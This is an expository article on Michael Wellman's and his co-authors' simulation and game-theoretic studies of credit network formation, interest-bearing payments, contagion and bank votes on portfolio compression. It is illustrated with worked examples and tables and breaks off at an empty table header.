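# Michael Wellman's studies of strategic behavior in credit networks and systemic risk

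## How the studies model credit, debt and self-interested agents

Michael Wellman, a professor of computer science at the University of Michigan, and his co-authors study financial networks in which every lender, bank or customer pursues its own interest. They ask whether the participants' choices raise or lower systemic risk, the risk that trouble at some institutions damages the financial network as a whole. Banks lend to one another, so a loss at one can cause losses at its creditors, but a bank deciding whom to lend to or which debts to cancel may consider only its own gains and losses. Wellman's group simulates small financial systems, gives the participants a choice of simple programmed rules, and works out which rules they would settle on.

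The earliest of these papers are about how credit networks form. *Strategic Formation of Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2015) is the full account of work they had presented in parts at a workshop in 2011 and at two conferences in 2012. In 2016 Frank Cheng, Junming Liu, Kareem Amin and Wellman added interest rates to the model. Katherine Mayo, a doctoral student of Wellman's, then applied it to banks and their customers. Between 2021 and 2024 Mayo, Wellman and others published studies of when banks agree to cancel cycles of debt, which customers they allow to send instant payments, and how they guard against fraud. Mayo's *A Strategic Agent-Based Analysis of Economic and Technological Changes in Financial Networks* (2024) brings these later studies together.

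In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) explained the motive for related research on automated trading. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, and Wellman argued that this secrecy creates risk because the public has an interest in how trading practices affect the fairness, efficiency and stability of markets. The research aimed to separate the practices and circumstances that help from those that hurt, and to find rules that favor the helpful ones. Although the testimony concerned markets rather than credit networks, the credit studies follow the same plan.

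### Credit networks

A credit network is a graph of who trusts whom, and for how much. The capacity of an edge from A to B is the number of B's IOUs that A is willing to accept. Dandekar and colleagues report that four groups of researchers invented the model independently, for purposes as different as informal borrowing and blocking spam.

The model's main attraction is that it lets strangers trade. Suppose agent U will accept IOUs from V worth up to 5, and V will accept IOUs from W worth up to 3. W wants a service worth 2 from U, who does not trust W at all. So W gives V an IOU for 2, V gives U an IOU for 2, and U performs the service. U will then accept only 3 more from V, and V only 1 more from W.

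| Edge | Before the payment | After the payment |
|---|---|---|
| U to V | 5 | 3 |
| V to W | 3 | 1 |
| V to U | 0 | 2 |
| W to V | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows appear because an agent always accepts its own IOUs as payment. The payment redistributes credit but leaves the total at 8. If W had wanted a service worth 4, the payment would have failed, because V accepts at most 3 of W's IOUs.

Suppose W vanishes without honoring its debts. V is left with 2 worthless IOUs, but U loses nothing because it holds only IOUs from V. In general, a default hurts only the agents who lent directly to the defaulter, and each of them loses at most the credit it gave. This containment depends on the assumption that V's loss does not make V more likely to default. That holds in the 2015 simulations, which draw each agent's probability of default at random at the start.

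The simple model does not represent interest. The 2016 financial credit network adds it by recording available credit and outstanding debt on separate edges. In Mayo's example, A offers B 50 units of credit at a rate of at least 10%. When B draws 20 units, this creates a debt edge from B to A for 20 units at 10%, and the credit edge from A to B falls from 50 to 30.

Mayo's extension divides the nodes into banks and customers. Banks all extend credit to one another, while customers connect only to banks, and the direction of the edges shows the type of relationship. A customer's deposit of 100 units is represented by a debt edge from the bank to the customer, because the bank owes that money back. If the customer would keep up to 150 in the account, a credit edge of 50 runs from the customer to the bank. For a credit card the directions are reversed, because the bank extends the credit and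 the customer owes the debt.

When this customer pays 10 units to a customer of another bank, the sender's deposit falls to 90, the sender's bank owes the receiver's bank 10, and the receiver's deposit grows by 10. Mayo can represent an instant or a slow payment by changing when each update happens. A fraudster node can spend from a customer's account, and a special edge between the fraudster and the customer records the amount. Every other edge changes as it would in an honest payment.

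### Debts between banks and how they settle

In Mayo's study of debt cancellation, losses are no longer contained. The banks already owe each other money, and each relies on what it collects to pay its own debts. If one bank cannot pay in full, its creditors may fail, and then their creditors, a spread of insolvency called contagion.

Dandekar and colleagues contrast credit networks with a 2011 model of contagion by Blume and co-authors. In that model, an agent benefits only from its direct links but can be harmed when distant agents fail. In a credit network, an agent benefits from long chains of trust and bears risk only from its direct links. This difference affects any conclusion about systemic risk, because a network that looks safe under the first set of assumptions may be dangerous under the second.

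Working out which banks fail after a shock requires a rule for settling debts, which Mayo takes from two earlier papers. Eisenberg and Noe (2001) represented banks as nodes and their debts as edges to study systemic risk. Rogers and Veraart (2013) added the recovery rate, the fraction of an insolvent bank's assets that can still go to its creditors after default costs.

A bank's assets are its external assets, such as outside investments, plus what other banks owe it. If its assets fall short of its debts, it is insolvent, and it divides what it recovers among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each of them. With a recovery rate α, an insolvent bank *i* pays creditor *j*:

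α × (external assets of *i* + payments *i* receives) × (debt of *i* to *j* ÷ total debt of *i*)

The payments that *i* receives depend on whether its debtors are solvent, and in a cycle of debts they may also depend on what *i* itself pays. The researcher therefore has to find a set of mutually consistent payments. Rogers and Veraart's algorithm finds such a set by repeated adjustment. They allowed the recovery rate for external assets to differ from the rate for claims on other banks, but Mayo sets the two equal.

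A small example shows how much depends on α. Bank P owes 8 to bank Q and 2 to bank R. After a shock, P has 2 in external assets and collects 4 from its debtors, so it has 6 against debts of 10 and is insolvent. Q has 1 of its own and owes 5 to bank S.

- If α is 1, P distributes all 6 and Q receives 4.8. Q then has 5.8, pays S in full and survives.
- If α is 0.5, P distributes only 3 and Q receives 2.4. Q then has 3.4, which is less than 5, so Q fails too. Half of Q's assets go to default costs, and S receives 1.7 instead of 5.

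The shock and the debts are the same in both cases. Only the recovery rate decides whether the insolvency stops at P.

### Finding out what self-interested agents do

Settlement rules determine what follows from the banks' choices, but the studies also need a way to model how banks choose. Historical data are of limited use because banks keep much of their data private, as Mayo notes, and nobody has records of how people behaved under a payment service that does not yet exist. Game theory is another option, but its usual methods require a mathematical expression for the payoffs, which is rarely possible to write when dozens of agents trade, borrow and default at random.

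Wellman's group uses empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA), in which researchers estimate a game's payoffs by simulation and then search the estimated game for equilibria. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method back to about 2000 and surveys what researchers have done with it since.

Researchers begin by writing heuristic strategies, which are simple rules that turn what an agent knows into a decision. In the study of network formation, one such rule is to offer 2 units of credit to each of the three agents least likely to default, and another is to lend to nobody.

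The researchers then pick a strategy profile, a list of which strategy each agent uses, and run the simulation. One run of the network-formation game contains 10,000 transaction requests. Because chance affects the result, they repeat the run and take each strategy's average payoff. For the game in which banks vote on canceling debts, Mayo ran every profile at least a million times.

The studies then use these payoffs to look for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile from which no single agent gains by changing its own strategy. An equilibrium may be mixed, meaning that agents choose among several strategies with fixed probabilities.

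There are too many strategy profiles to simulate each one a million times. Mayo's voting game has 10 banks and 16 strategies. Because the banks are interchangeable, a profile only has to specify how many banks use each strategy, but that still leaves over 3.2 million distinct profiles.

Mayo therefore uses a procedure called subgame search. It starts with the smallest possible games, in which every bank must use the same single strategy. For each game, the program simulates what happens if one bank switches strategy and the other nine do not. If no switch raises that bank's payoff by more than a small tolerance, the shared strategy is an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, the program adds the most profitable alternative to the permitted strategies, simulates the strategy combinations it has not yet run, and solves this larger subgame. It then tests the resulting equilibrium in the same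 way. Less profitable alternatives go on a reserve list, which the program uses only if the main search finds no equilibrium.

Across six versions of the voting game, which differ only in the recovery rate, the search needed between 12,109 and 78,247 profiles, or at most about 2.4% of the total.

Network formation is harder to analyze because the benefit of long chains of credit appears only in a large population. Dandekar and colleagues simulated 61 agents. A game of that size has 1,953 strategy profiles with three strategies and 41,664 with four. They therefore used deviation-preserving reduction, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman published in 2012, to approximate the 61-player game with a six-player one.

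Each of the six players treats itself as one agent and each of the other five as a block of 12, for a total of 61. Suppose that one of the six plays strategy *a*, three play *b* and two play *c*. To find the payoff to *a*, the researchers simulate 61 agents, of whom 1 plays *a*, 36 play *b* and 24 play *c*. To find the payoff to *b*, they run a different simulation, in which 12 agents play *a*, 25 play *b* (two blocks of 12 plus the agent under study) and 24 play *c*. A game with three strategies then requires simulating 63 full-size profiles instead of 1,953.

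The reduction preserves the effect of one agent changing its strategy, which is what the definition of equilibrium depends on. It loses detail about the rest of the population, on the assumption that payoffs change little when a few more or fewer agents play a given strategy. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. Their evidence that it is usually small comes from other games. For instance, in his 2018 thesis, Erik Brinkman applied the reduction to financial markets with up to 216 agents and found that the error was small compared with the ordinary variability of the simulations.

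### How far to trust an equilibrium found this way

An equilibrium found by EGTA is an equilibrium only among the strategies the researchers included. A bank might do better with a seventeenth rule, which could change the whole pattern of behavior. Adding strategies does not always bring the result closer to an equilibrium of the full game. Wellman and colleagues show this with a two-player game that has four strategies. When only the first is available, a player at the equilibrium could gain 3 by switching to a strategy outside the set. The possible gain rises to 4 when the second strategy is added and to 5 with the third, and it falls to zero only when the fourth is added.

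After Dandekar and colleagues found an equilibrium, their program varied the number of borrowers and the size of the loans in an existing rule to look for a version that would beat it, and added any winner to the game. But the search used only the researchers' own list of criteria for choosing borrowers, so agents could not choose them on any other basis. In Mayo's voting game, the list of 16 rules is fixed from the start.

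The equilibria are also approximate. The search tolerates small gains from switching strategies, and with too few runs, chance can make an unstable profile look stable. Chance is a minor problem for Mayo's voting game, which uses at least a million runs per profile. A more serious problem is that a game can have several equilibria, and subgame search may stop before finding them all. The equilibrium behavior reported for the banks may therefore be only one of the outcomes that could last.

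There is little theory on how an equilibrium among a handful of rules relates to one in the unrestricted game. Wellman and colleagues write that confidence generally rests on experimental evidence. The simulator is also simplified, and more searching cannot correct for what it leaves out.

### Two ratios with one name

After working out what self-interested agents do, the researchers compare the result with the best the network could have achieved. Both groups of papers call this measure the price of anarchy, but they calculate it differently, so a reader who moves from one to the other can easily mistake a good result for a bad one.

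Dandekar and colleagues define the price of anarchy in the standard way, as the best achievable total welfare divided by the total welfare of the worst equilibrium. If the best network has a total welfare of 100 and the worst equilibrium has 80, the price of anarchy is 1.25. The ideal value is 1, and there is no upper limit.

Mayo defines the price of anarchy as the banks' total equity (assets minus debts) when they vote on whether to cancel a cycle of debts, divided by their total equity under the better of the two possible decisions. If the vote leads to equity of 80 and the better decision gives 100, the ratio is 0.8, so a higher price of anarchy is a better result. "Share of optimal equity" would be a clearer name. The standard measure puts the optimum on top of the fraction and uses only the worst equilibrium, while Mayo reports an average across simulated networks and equilibria, so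 inverting her ratio does not give the standard measure.

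## Do self-interested agents build good credit networks?

Dandekar and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in a credit network can be 1, the best possible value, or can grow without limit, depending on assumptions about what agents know and whether they need intermediaries. They then simulated cases too complicated for proof. Self-interested agents captured most of the potential gains from trade where those gains were large, but in many of the less favorable settings they could also end up lending nothing.

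### Lending among neighbors

In the most favorable case, each agent completely trusts a fixed set of neighbors and nobody else. It divides a fixed credit budget among them and trades only with them, without intermediaries. In the 2012 version of the paper, Dandekar and colleagues gave the example of people evading internet censorship, who share proxy server addresses only with friends and acquaintances because discovery may bring severe penalties.

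Agents want their purchases to succeed. A payment from U to V uses up credit in one direction and restores it in the other, so in the long run only the total credit between them matters, whoever gave it. If every payment is for one unit and the total credit is c, a payment succeeds with probability c/(c + 1). When U and V each offer the other 1 unit, that probability is 2/3. If U offers one more unit, it rises to 3/4. V gains as much as U does, because the theorem assumes that they buy from each other equally often.

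When U moves credit from one neighbor to another, its neighbors' payoffs therefore change by the same total as its own, so any gain to U raises the network's total welfare by twice as much. This makes the interaction a potential game, meaning that when any agent switches strategy, a single function changes by the amount that agent gains. Here the function is half of total welfare. If agents revise their lending one at a time, each change that benefits the agent making it also raises total welfare, and the process leads to an equilibrium.

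The agents could still get stuck at an equilibrium worse than the best one. But Dandekar and colleagues show that every equilibrium maximizes welfare if large payments are no more likely than small ones, payment sizes have no upper limit, and their distribution is smooth. Each extra unit of credit then adds no more than the one before, so welfare has no lower peak at which the agents could stop.

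### Intermediaries with nothing to gain

The guarantee fails when payments can pass through intermediaries. Dandekar and colleagues show this with four agents in a line, a, b, d and e. Each has 1 unit of credit and can lend only to an adjacent agent.

Suppose that nearly all the demand for trade is between the two ends, with 48% of attempted purchases going from a to e and 48% from e to a. Trade between a and b accounts for only 1% in each direction, as does trade between d and e. In one equilibrium, a and b lend to each other, and so do d and e. Payments within each pair succeed with probability 2/3, but a and e cannot trade because no credit connects b with d.

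If b lent its unit to d instead, a payment between a and e would succeed with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/6. The table gives each agent's rate of successful purchases.

| Agent | b lends to a (equilibrium) | b lends to d (optimum) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.007 | 0.085 |
| b | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| d | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| e | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Total | 0.027 | 0.183 |

Total welfare would be almost seven times as high, but b would lose a little, so b does not switch. Neither b nor d earns anything by carrying other agents' payments, and in the model a and e cannot pay them for it. As local trade becomes rarer, b's loss from switching shrinks toward zero, but b still has no reason to switch, so the price of anarchy grows without limit.

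A longer line may have no pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each agent settles on one choice without randomizing. Dandekar and colleagues arrange six agents in the order a, b, d, e, h, j. Most of b's demand is for trade with j, and most of e's is for trade with a. When e lends to h, b can reach j by lending to d. That also opens a route between e and a. To strengthen this route, e moves its credit from h to d, which cuts b off from j. Agent b then goes back to lending to a, so e loses its route to a. Agent e lends to h again for its occasional trade with j, and the cycle repeats.

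### Public default risks and the star

Dandekar and colleagues also analyze a case in which each agent can lend to only one other, chosen freely, and faces a risk of default. Everyone knows each agent's probability of default, and every pair of agents trades equally often.

The best network is a star, in which every other agent lends to the one least likely to default. Because everybody accepts this hub's IOUs, an agent who has earned some can spend them anywhere, much like a common currency.

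Self-interested agents may never start building the star. Suppose perfectly reliable trade with one partner is worth 1, and a loan of 1 unit carries an expected loss of 0.6. The first agent to lend to the hub gains one partner, with whom half its payments succeed, so the loan brings in only 0.5, less than the expected loss. A second lender would also reach the first one through the hub, so its loan would bring in 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent therefore gains from lending only if another agent has already lent. The empty network is an equilibrium with zero welfare, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

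Credit networks can still be inefficient when every agent is required to lend. In a large population, every pure equilibrium is then a star, but the hub may be a risky agent even when a safer one is available. A lender who leaves a risky hub for a safer agent lowers its expected loss, but almost every payment it makes must then pass through one more link. Dandekar and colleagues construct a case in which nobody gains by leaving, and the ratio of the best possible welfare to the equilibrium welfare grows in proportion to the number of agents.

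Their hopeful result concerns "greedy" agents, who lend to whoever is least likely to default. If no two agents have the same default probability, one round of greedy lending produces the best star from any starting point. This gives only limited support for self-interest, because the first agent to leave a risky hub in the case above would follow the greedy rule but gain nothing. The network's shape also depends on the order of events. If agents arrive one at a time and each makes the most profitable single loan, each newcomer lends either to the previous arrival or to the agent that the previous arrival lent to. The resulting network resembles a comb, with a chain of agents as its spine.

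Whether the star is optimal also depends on how the model counts losses. The payoff formula subtracts the loans that lenders lose if the hub defaults, but not the trades that would fail without the hub.

### Simulations with 61 agents

The simulations let agents lend to several others and trade more with some than with others. Wellman and Wiedenbeck (2012), in *An empirical game-theoretic analysis of credit network formation*, had already simulated 61 agents in eight environments. They found that credit networks formed when trades were valuable enough or default was rare enough. The 2015 study covers 12 environments, which differ in three respects:

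- The average probability of default is 10%, 33% or 50%.
- A buyer gains on average 0.1 or 0.5 from a purchase that costs 1.
- Default risks are either public or partly private. When they are partly private, an agent sees 100 samples of a neighbor's behavior, 10 for an agent two steps away in the social network, one at three steps and none beyond that.

In every strategy but one, an agent ranks the others by a criterion such as low default risk or frequent trade, then offers a set amount of credit to a set number of those at the top. In the remaining strategy, the agent lends to nobody. Dandekar and colleagues used 32 strategies and simulated 165,536 strategy profiles of the full population, each at least 1,000 times. They then searched for equilibria in the reduced six-player game. In the table, "trade" means lending to agents with whom the lender trades often or profitably.

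| Average default risk | Buyer's average gain | Equilibria with public risks | Equilibria with partly private risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | star, trade, no credit | trade, no credit |
| 10% | 0.5 | star, trade | trade |
| 33% | 0.1 | star, no credit | no credit |
| 33% | 0.5 | star | trade |
| 50% | 0.1 | star, no credit | no credit |
| 50% | 0.5 | star, no credit | trade, no credit |

Star-like networks appear in every environment with public risks and in none with partly private risks. When risks are public, agents who look for safe borrowers all choose the same ones. When risks are partly private, agents have the most evidence about others close to them, and 95% of the borrowers they rank among the five safest are at most two steps away. One strategy creates a star around arbitrarily chosen agents, but it never appears in an equilibrium, so agreeing on a hub is evidently not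 enough if the hub is likely to default.

The abstract of the 2015 paper keeps the 2012 abstract's claim that stars arise under partly private risks when defaults are relatively rare. The newer results do not support this claim, since no stars appear under such risks even when the average probability of default is only 10%.

A no-credit equilibrium appears in eight of the 12 environments. Welfare in that equilibrium is zero, so by the standard definition the price of anarchy is infinite in all eight. Credit forms in every equilibrium only where buyers gain a lot and the average default risk is 10% or 33%. Equilibrium networks achieve most of the available welfare in the most favorable environments, but networks that form in poor environments produce little. Dandekar and colleagues estimate the optimum as the highest welfare in any profile they simulated. The true optimum may be higher, in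 which case the agents achieved a smaller share of it than these results suggest.

The results may depend on which strategies the researchers considered, since they picked the first 17 informally after a preliminary study. They point out that an automated search added 15 more and the kinds of equilibrium stayed the same. This is only partly convincing, because the search never tried new criteria for choosing borrowers. The details of the equilibria also depended heavily on the search. With partly private risks, every equilibrium in which agents lend consists entirely of strategies the search generated, all of which offer a single unit to each of several borrowers. The finding that stars need public information is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much credit agents would issue.

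### Charging interest

In these models an agent who offers credit bears the whole risk of default, while everyone who can route payments through the new link shares the benefit, so agents lend too little. As a remedy, Cheng, Liu and colleagues proposed charging interest, as real lenders do (*Strategic Payment Routing in Financial Credit Networks*, 2016). An intermediary could then earn the difference between the rate it receives and the rate it pays, which would give an agent in b's position a reason to connect the two halves of the line.

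Interest also restricts payments, because Cheng and colleagues assume that no intermediary will carry a payment at a loss. The rates along a route must therefore stay level or fall from payer to receiver. In their example, Bob buys a car for $25,000 with a loan at 20% from a consumer lender. The lender gives up a bank deposit that earned 2%, its bank borrows from the dealer's bank at 1%, and the dealer's account pays no interest. Each intermediary earns at least as much interest as it pays.

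Bob's friend Joan would lend to him at 10%, but she would have to borrow the money on a credit card at 16%. The payment fails at 10% but works if Bob offers her 16%, which is still cheaper for him than 20%. If Joan already owed Bob money at 10%, he could not use that debt to pay through her card, because the rate on an existing debt is fixed. In random networks of 200 agents with an average of 10 links each, forbidding payers to offer more than the agreed rate on new loans made payments fail almost three times as often as in a network without interest.

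Debts at low rates block later payments, so a payer who takes the cheapest route can make trade harder for others. Cheng and colleagues studied this conflict with 100 agents, who chose among three rules: minimize the interest they pay, spend other agents' IOUs before drawing on credit lines, or always pay the highest rate in the network. Average payoffs were highest when everyone paid the highest rate, but any one agent always did better with another rule.

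| Average links per agent | All pay the highest rate | All spend IOUs first | All minimize interest | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 145 | 139 | 132 | either of the other two rules |
| 15 | 180 | 178 | 177 | spend IOUs first |
| 22 | 193 | 192 | 192 | spend IOUs first |

Self-interest thus made results at most 9% worse than the best of these three outcomes in the sparsest network, and about 1% worse or less in the others. But Cheng and colleagues generated the networks at random instead of letting agents form them. They left open whether interest payments would lead agents to issue more credit, which was the original problem.

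### When losses spread

In all these models, a default harms only the defaulter's direct lenders. Contagion changes the incentives, because a loan can then harm people who had no part in it.

Erol and Vohra (2014), in *Network Formation and Systemic Risk*, found that fear of contagion can make agents form efficient networks. Their agents form joint ventures in pairs, and each venture independently turns out well or badly. In the main version of the model, contagion is so strong that one bad venture brings down everyone connected to it, directly or through others. An agent with more partners has more to gain but is also exposed to every venture in its cluster.

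Suppose that each venture succeeds with probability 0.9 and that a successful one is worth 1 to each partner. In a cluster of four agents who all work with one another, each agent has three ventures and gains from them only if all six in the cluster succeed, so its expected payoff is 3 × 0.9⁶, or 1.59. A cluster of three gives 1.46 and a cluster of five gives 1.39, so agents form separate clusters of four, which also maximizes their total payoff. Agents take the danger of an additional link into account because it threatens them as much as everyone else in the cluster.

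An efficient network in this model is not necessarily safe. If the chance of success rises to 0.95, the best cluster size rises to five. Each agent's probability of default falls from 47% to 40%, but in a population of 20 the probability that all agents default rises from 2.3% to 2.6%, because there are fewer separate clusters.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2014) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks*. In their model, banks can lend to one another or keep cash, and a lender can charge a borrower more for making risky loans of its own. This pricing works perfectly in a chain of three banks, where bank 3 lends to bank 2, which may lend to bank 1. If a loan to bank 1 would create too much risk, bank 3 offers bank 2 a lower rate for not making it.

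In a ring of many banks, each lender still makes its borrower account for the risk to the lender, but no bank accounts for the risk to the lender's creditors and those beyond them. When the profit from lending falls within a certain range, every bank lends even though total welfare would be higher if one kept its cash and broke the ring. Banks may also lend to too few borrowers, because spreading loans more widely can expose a bank to more sources of trouble, even though it would shorten chains of default.

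The two conclusions differ largely because of who suffers from a risky link. In Erol and Vohra's model, a risky link can harm everyone in the cluster, including those who created it, and any group of agents can rearrange its partnerships together. In the ring, the shock is small enough that defaults stop before reaching every bank, and distant banks have no say in the contracts that endanger them. Erol and Vohra's own variations support this explanation. When they weaken contagion so that an agent with only good ventures defaults only if all its partners do, the networks that no agent or pair wants to change have almost twice the efficient number of links. Even with strong contagion, clusters of the wrong size can persist if only pairs of agents can coordinate.

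Self-interested banks can also produce bad outcomes in other models of contagion. In *Systemic risk shifting in financial networks* (2020), banks have an incentive to fail together with their counterparties, which raises systemic risk. In *Systemic Credit Freezes in Financial Lending Networks* (2019), banks' fear of future defaults can stop lending throughout the system after a small change in risk. This outcome resembles the no-credit equilibrium of Dandekar and colleagues, which arises without contagion.

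### Hubs in the Lightning Network

The Lightning Network, a system for fast Bitcoin payments, offers some evidence on whether hubs form in practice. Two users open a channel by locking up bitcoin, and their payments shift the balance between them. As in a credit network, users without a shared channel can pay each other through intermediaries. Unlike b and d, these intermediaries can charge fees.

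Theory also predicts hubs. In *Payment Networks as Creation Games* (2019), a small positive fee leads to a single star, while a fee above a certain level leads to several stars. *Ride the Lightning* (2019) identifies the star as both an equilibrium and the best network under the conditions closest to real payment networks.

Measurements of the Lightning Network are broadly consistent with this. In a 2022 lecture at Stanford, Ashish Goel, a co-author of the credit-network papers, cited figures from Martinazzi and Flori (2020). In January 2019, the median Lightning node had 3 channels but the average was about 12.5, so a minority of nodes had very many. According to earlier research described in *Topological and Temporal Stability Analysis of the Lightning Network* (2025), nodes tend to connect to large hubs even when these are far away. *Shared Channel Capacity and Node Lifetime* (2026) also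 describes strong centralization as an established finding.

This is evidence for the predicted shape, but not for the cause Dandekar and colleagues proposed. Lightning users lock up their money in advance, so they have little reason to choose a hub for its low default risk. Fees and good connections could explain the hubs equally well.

Goel does not regard the star network as a good outcome, although it maximizes welfare in his theorem. He told his students that hubs are good for efficiency but bad for robustness, decentralization and anonymity. He suggested that they design rules under which self-interested users would build a healthy network. Doing so would first require a definition of "healthy".

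## Should banks agree to cancel cycles of debt?

After banks have made loans, they can still change the network by canceling some of the debts. In portfolio compression, banks whose debts form a cycle subtract the smallest debt in the cycle from every debt in it. Suppose bank X owes 3 to Y, Y owes 2 to Z, and Z owes 5 to X. The smallest debt is 2, so after compression X owes 1, Y owes nothing, and Z owes 3. Total debt falls from 10 to 4, but no bank's net position changes. X is still owed 2 more than it owes, Y is still owed 1 more than it owes, and Z still owes 3 more than it is owed.

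Banks use compression mainly for derivatives they trade directly with one another. By 2021 TriOptima, the main provider of the service, had compressed contracts with a total face value of more than $2 quadrillion. That figure overstates the money at risk, because the payments due on a derivative are usually a small fraction of its face value.

How far a market can shrink depends on its structure. D'Errico and Roukny, in *Compressing over-the-counter markets*, studied transactions in credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default, and found that tightly knit, concentrated markets allow especially large reductions. Debts between ordinary companies offer less to cancel. Csáji, Mateiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Portfolio Compression for Priority-Proportional Clearing with Defaulting Costs*, sampled networks from about 1.3 million Romanian invoices. Companies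 had only about two links on average, and their debts mostly formed open chains, such as from retailer to manufacturer to supplier, rather than cycles.

### The case for always accepting

Mayo notes that banks generally agree when someone proposes a compression, perhaps to simplify their balance sheets or to comply with regulation. Both the Dodd–Frank Act in the United States and the European Market Infrastructure Regulation provide for compression. Charoenwong and van Vliet find in *Compression as an Alternative to Central Clearing* that it also lowers participants' capital costs.

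Compression can also block contagion. If Z in the example above loses everything, X stands to lose 5 before compression but only 3 afterwards, which makes X more likely to be able to pay its own creditors.

Veraart (2022), in *When does portfolio compression reduce systemic risk?*, calls a compression harmful if it causes the failure of a bank that would otherwise have survived. She proved that such harm can occur only if a bank on the compressed cycle fails, and that it never occurs when the recovery rate, the usable fraction of a failed bank's assets, is zero. Harm is possible at any positive recovery rate.

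### How canceling debts can bring down another bank

The harm occurs because a failed bank's other creditors lose money that the cycle would have brought them. Steffen Schuldenzucker and Sven Seuken devised a five-bank network that shows this; the amounts below are invented. A owes B, B owes C and C owes A in a cycle. B also owes D, and D owes E. Every debt is 10. After a shock, C has outside assets of 10, D has 6 and the others have none. The recovery rate is 0.8.

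Without compression, C pays A from its own assets and A pays B. B now has 10 but owes 20, so it fails. After default costs it has 8 left, and it pays 4 each to C and D. D then has exactly the 10 it needs to pay E, so only B fails. C ends with 4 and E with 10, for a total equity of 14.

With compression, the three debts in the cycle disappear. B has nothing, so it pays D nothing. D has only its own 6 to pay a debt of 10, so it fails too, and E receives 4.8. C keeps its 10, and total equity is 14.8.

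Compression thus causes an extra failure but raises total equity, so whether to accept it depends on which of the two is used as the measure. Canceling a debt is equivalent to paying it at full value before default costs apply. Without compression, 10 units pass through a failing B, which loses 2 of them. With compression, nothing passes through B, and D's failure destroys only 1.2.

The answer also changes with the recovery rate.

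| Recovery rate | Failures without compression | Failures with compression | Total equity without | Total equity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, D | B, D | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | B, D | B, D | 6.75 | 13 |
| 0.8 | B | B, D | 14 | 14.8 |
| 1 | B | B, D | 16 | 16 |

D needs 4 from B to survive, and B can pay that much only if the recovery rate is at least 0.8. Below that rate, D fails even with the cycle in place, so keeping the cycle only adds default costs. At 0.8 or above, the cycle cushions the shock by bringing in money that B shares with D.

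Compression also changes who bears the loss. At a recovery rate of 0.8, C's equity rises from 4 to 10 while E's falls from 10 to 4.8. B owed C and D the same amount, but the cancellation in effect pays C in full and leaves D with nothing. Amini and Minca (2020), in *Clearing financial networks*, raise this concern about real markets, where those left out of a compression may in practice become junior creditors, who collect only after others.

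D and E have no vote, because only the banks on the cycle decide. C gains from the compression, and A and B end with nothing either way, so all three may well accept. In *Portfolio Compression*, Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2018) give an example in which every participant prefers a compression that harms society. If D also owed money to A, A could lose from D's failure and might veto the proposal.

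Schuldenzucker and colleagues also found in simulations that compression can make a system more resilient to small shocks but more vulnerable to large ones. A bank that votes before a shock therefore does not know whether compression will make the system more or less resilient to it.

### Ten banks vote

*A Strategic Analysis of Portfolio Compression* (Mayo and Wellman, 2021) models this uncertainty. Mayo's dissertation contains the fullest account. Each of 10 banks starts with outside assets of between 10 and 20. The simulation repeatedly picks two banks at random and has one borrow from the other, until the debts contain a cycle of at least three banks. Every bank is solvent at this point.

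The banks on the cycle then vote, and a single refusal blocks the compression. Each bank follows one of 16 rules. Under two of them, the bank always accepts or never accepts. Under the other 14, its vote depends on one of seven conditions or their opposites. These conditions use only what a bank knows about its own position, such as whether its outside assets exceed its debts or whether claims on other banks make up more than half of its assets.

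A severe shock follows the vote. Each bank on a cycle has put all its remaining outside assets into one of two investments, and each of the other banks has chosen one of the two or neither. One investment then fails completely. A bank on a cycle has a 50% chance of losing everything it holds outside the network, so in a cycle of three there is an 87.5% chance that at least one bank suffers this loss. Mayo designed the shock this way because compression matters only if a bank on the cycle fails. All banks then settle their debts, and each bank's payoff is what it has left, or zero if it has failed.

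Mayo and Wellman used EGTA to look for equilibria at six recovery rates. Universal acceptance is an equilibrium only when the recovery rate is zero, a case in which Veraart had proved that compression does no harm. At every positive rate, the banks rely mostly on rules that consider their assets or anticipate changes in the network.

The table shows how often they then agree. The last column gives the rule that would help a single bank most if all the other banks were limited to always accepting or never accepting.

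| Recovery rate | Cycles compressed | Average "yes" vote when a proposal fails | Most useful rule: accept if ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none fail | (all banks always accept) |
| 0.1 | 32% | 53% | claims on other banks are less than debts |
| 0.3 | 56% | 62% | outside assets are less than debts |
| 0.5 | 12% | 41% | the bank has creditors besides the next bank on the cycle |
| 0.7 | 30% | 39% | outside assets at least equal debts |
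| 1 | 36% | 53% | claims on other banks at least equal debts |

The unanimity requirement partly explains the low rate of compression. If three banks each independently had a 70% chance of accepting, only 34% of proposals would pass. At recovery rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, even the proposals that failed had the support of most voters on average.

The most useful rules reverse direction as the recovery rate rises. At low rates, a bank does best to accept when its assets fall short of its debts. At high rates, it does best to accept when they do not. (Mayo's prose describes the switch the other way round, but the dissertation's definitions of the rules and its table of results agree on this direction.)

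Mayo suggests that banks value compression as protection from contagion when recovery is low, and value the cycle as a cushion when recovery is high. This would explain the reversal if banks with few assets relative to their debts depend most on the rest of the network. When a failed debtor pays almost nothing, such a bank benefits from using its claim to cancel a debt of its own. When a failed debtor can pay most of what it owes, the claim is worth nearly as much without compression, and the bank may have more to fear from a compression that leaves another of its debtors short of cash, as happened to D. The simulations do not test this mechanism directly.

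### Does the vote make the network safer?

Mayo measures the effect on systemic risk in three ways. The most favorable result is for the share of optimal equity, which is total equity after the vote as a fraction of total equity under the better decision. This share averages close to 1 at every recovery rate.

Mayo compares the banks that fail after the vote with those that would fail without compression. The vote usually makes no difference, either because the banks reject the proposal or because the same banks fail with compression. When compression does change which banks fail, it is rarely harmful in Veraart's sense. Comparing total equity instead gives more cases of both benefit and harm.

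Mayo also reports how often a vote that raised total equity changed which banks failed, using 10,000 simulated networks for each equilibrium.

| Recovery rate | Networks where the vote raised equity | Fewer failures | No harm, no bank saved | A new failure |
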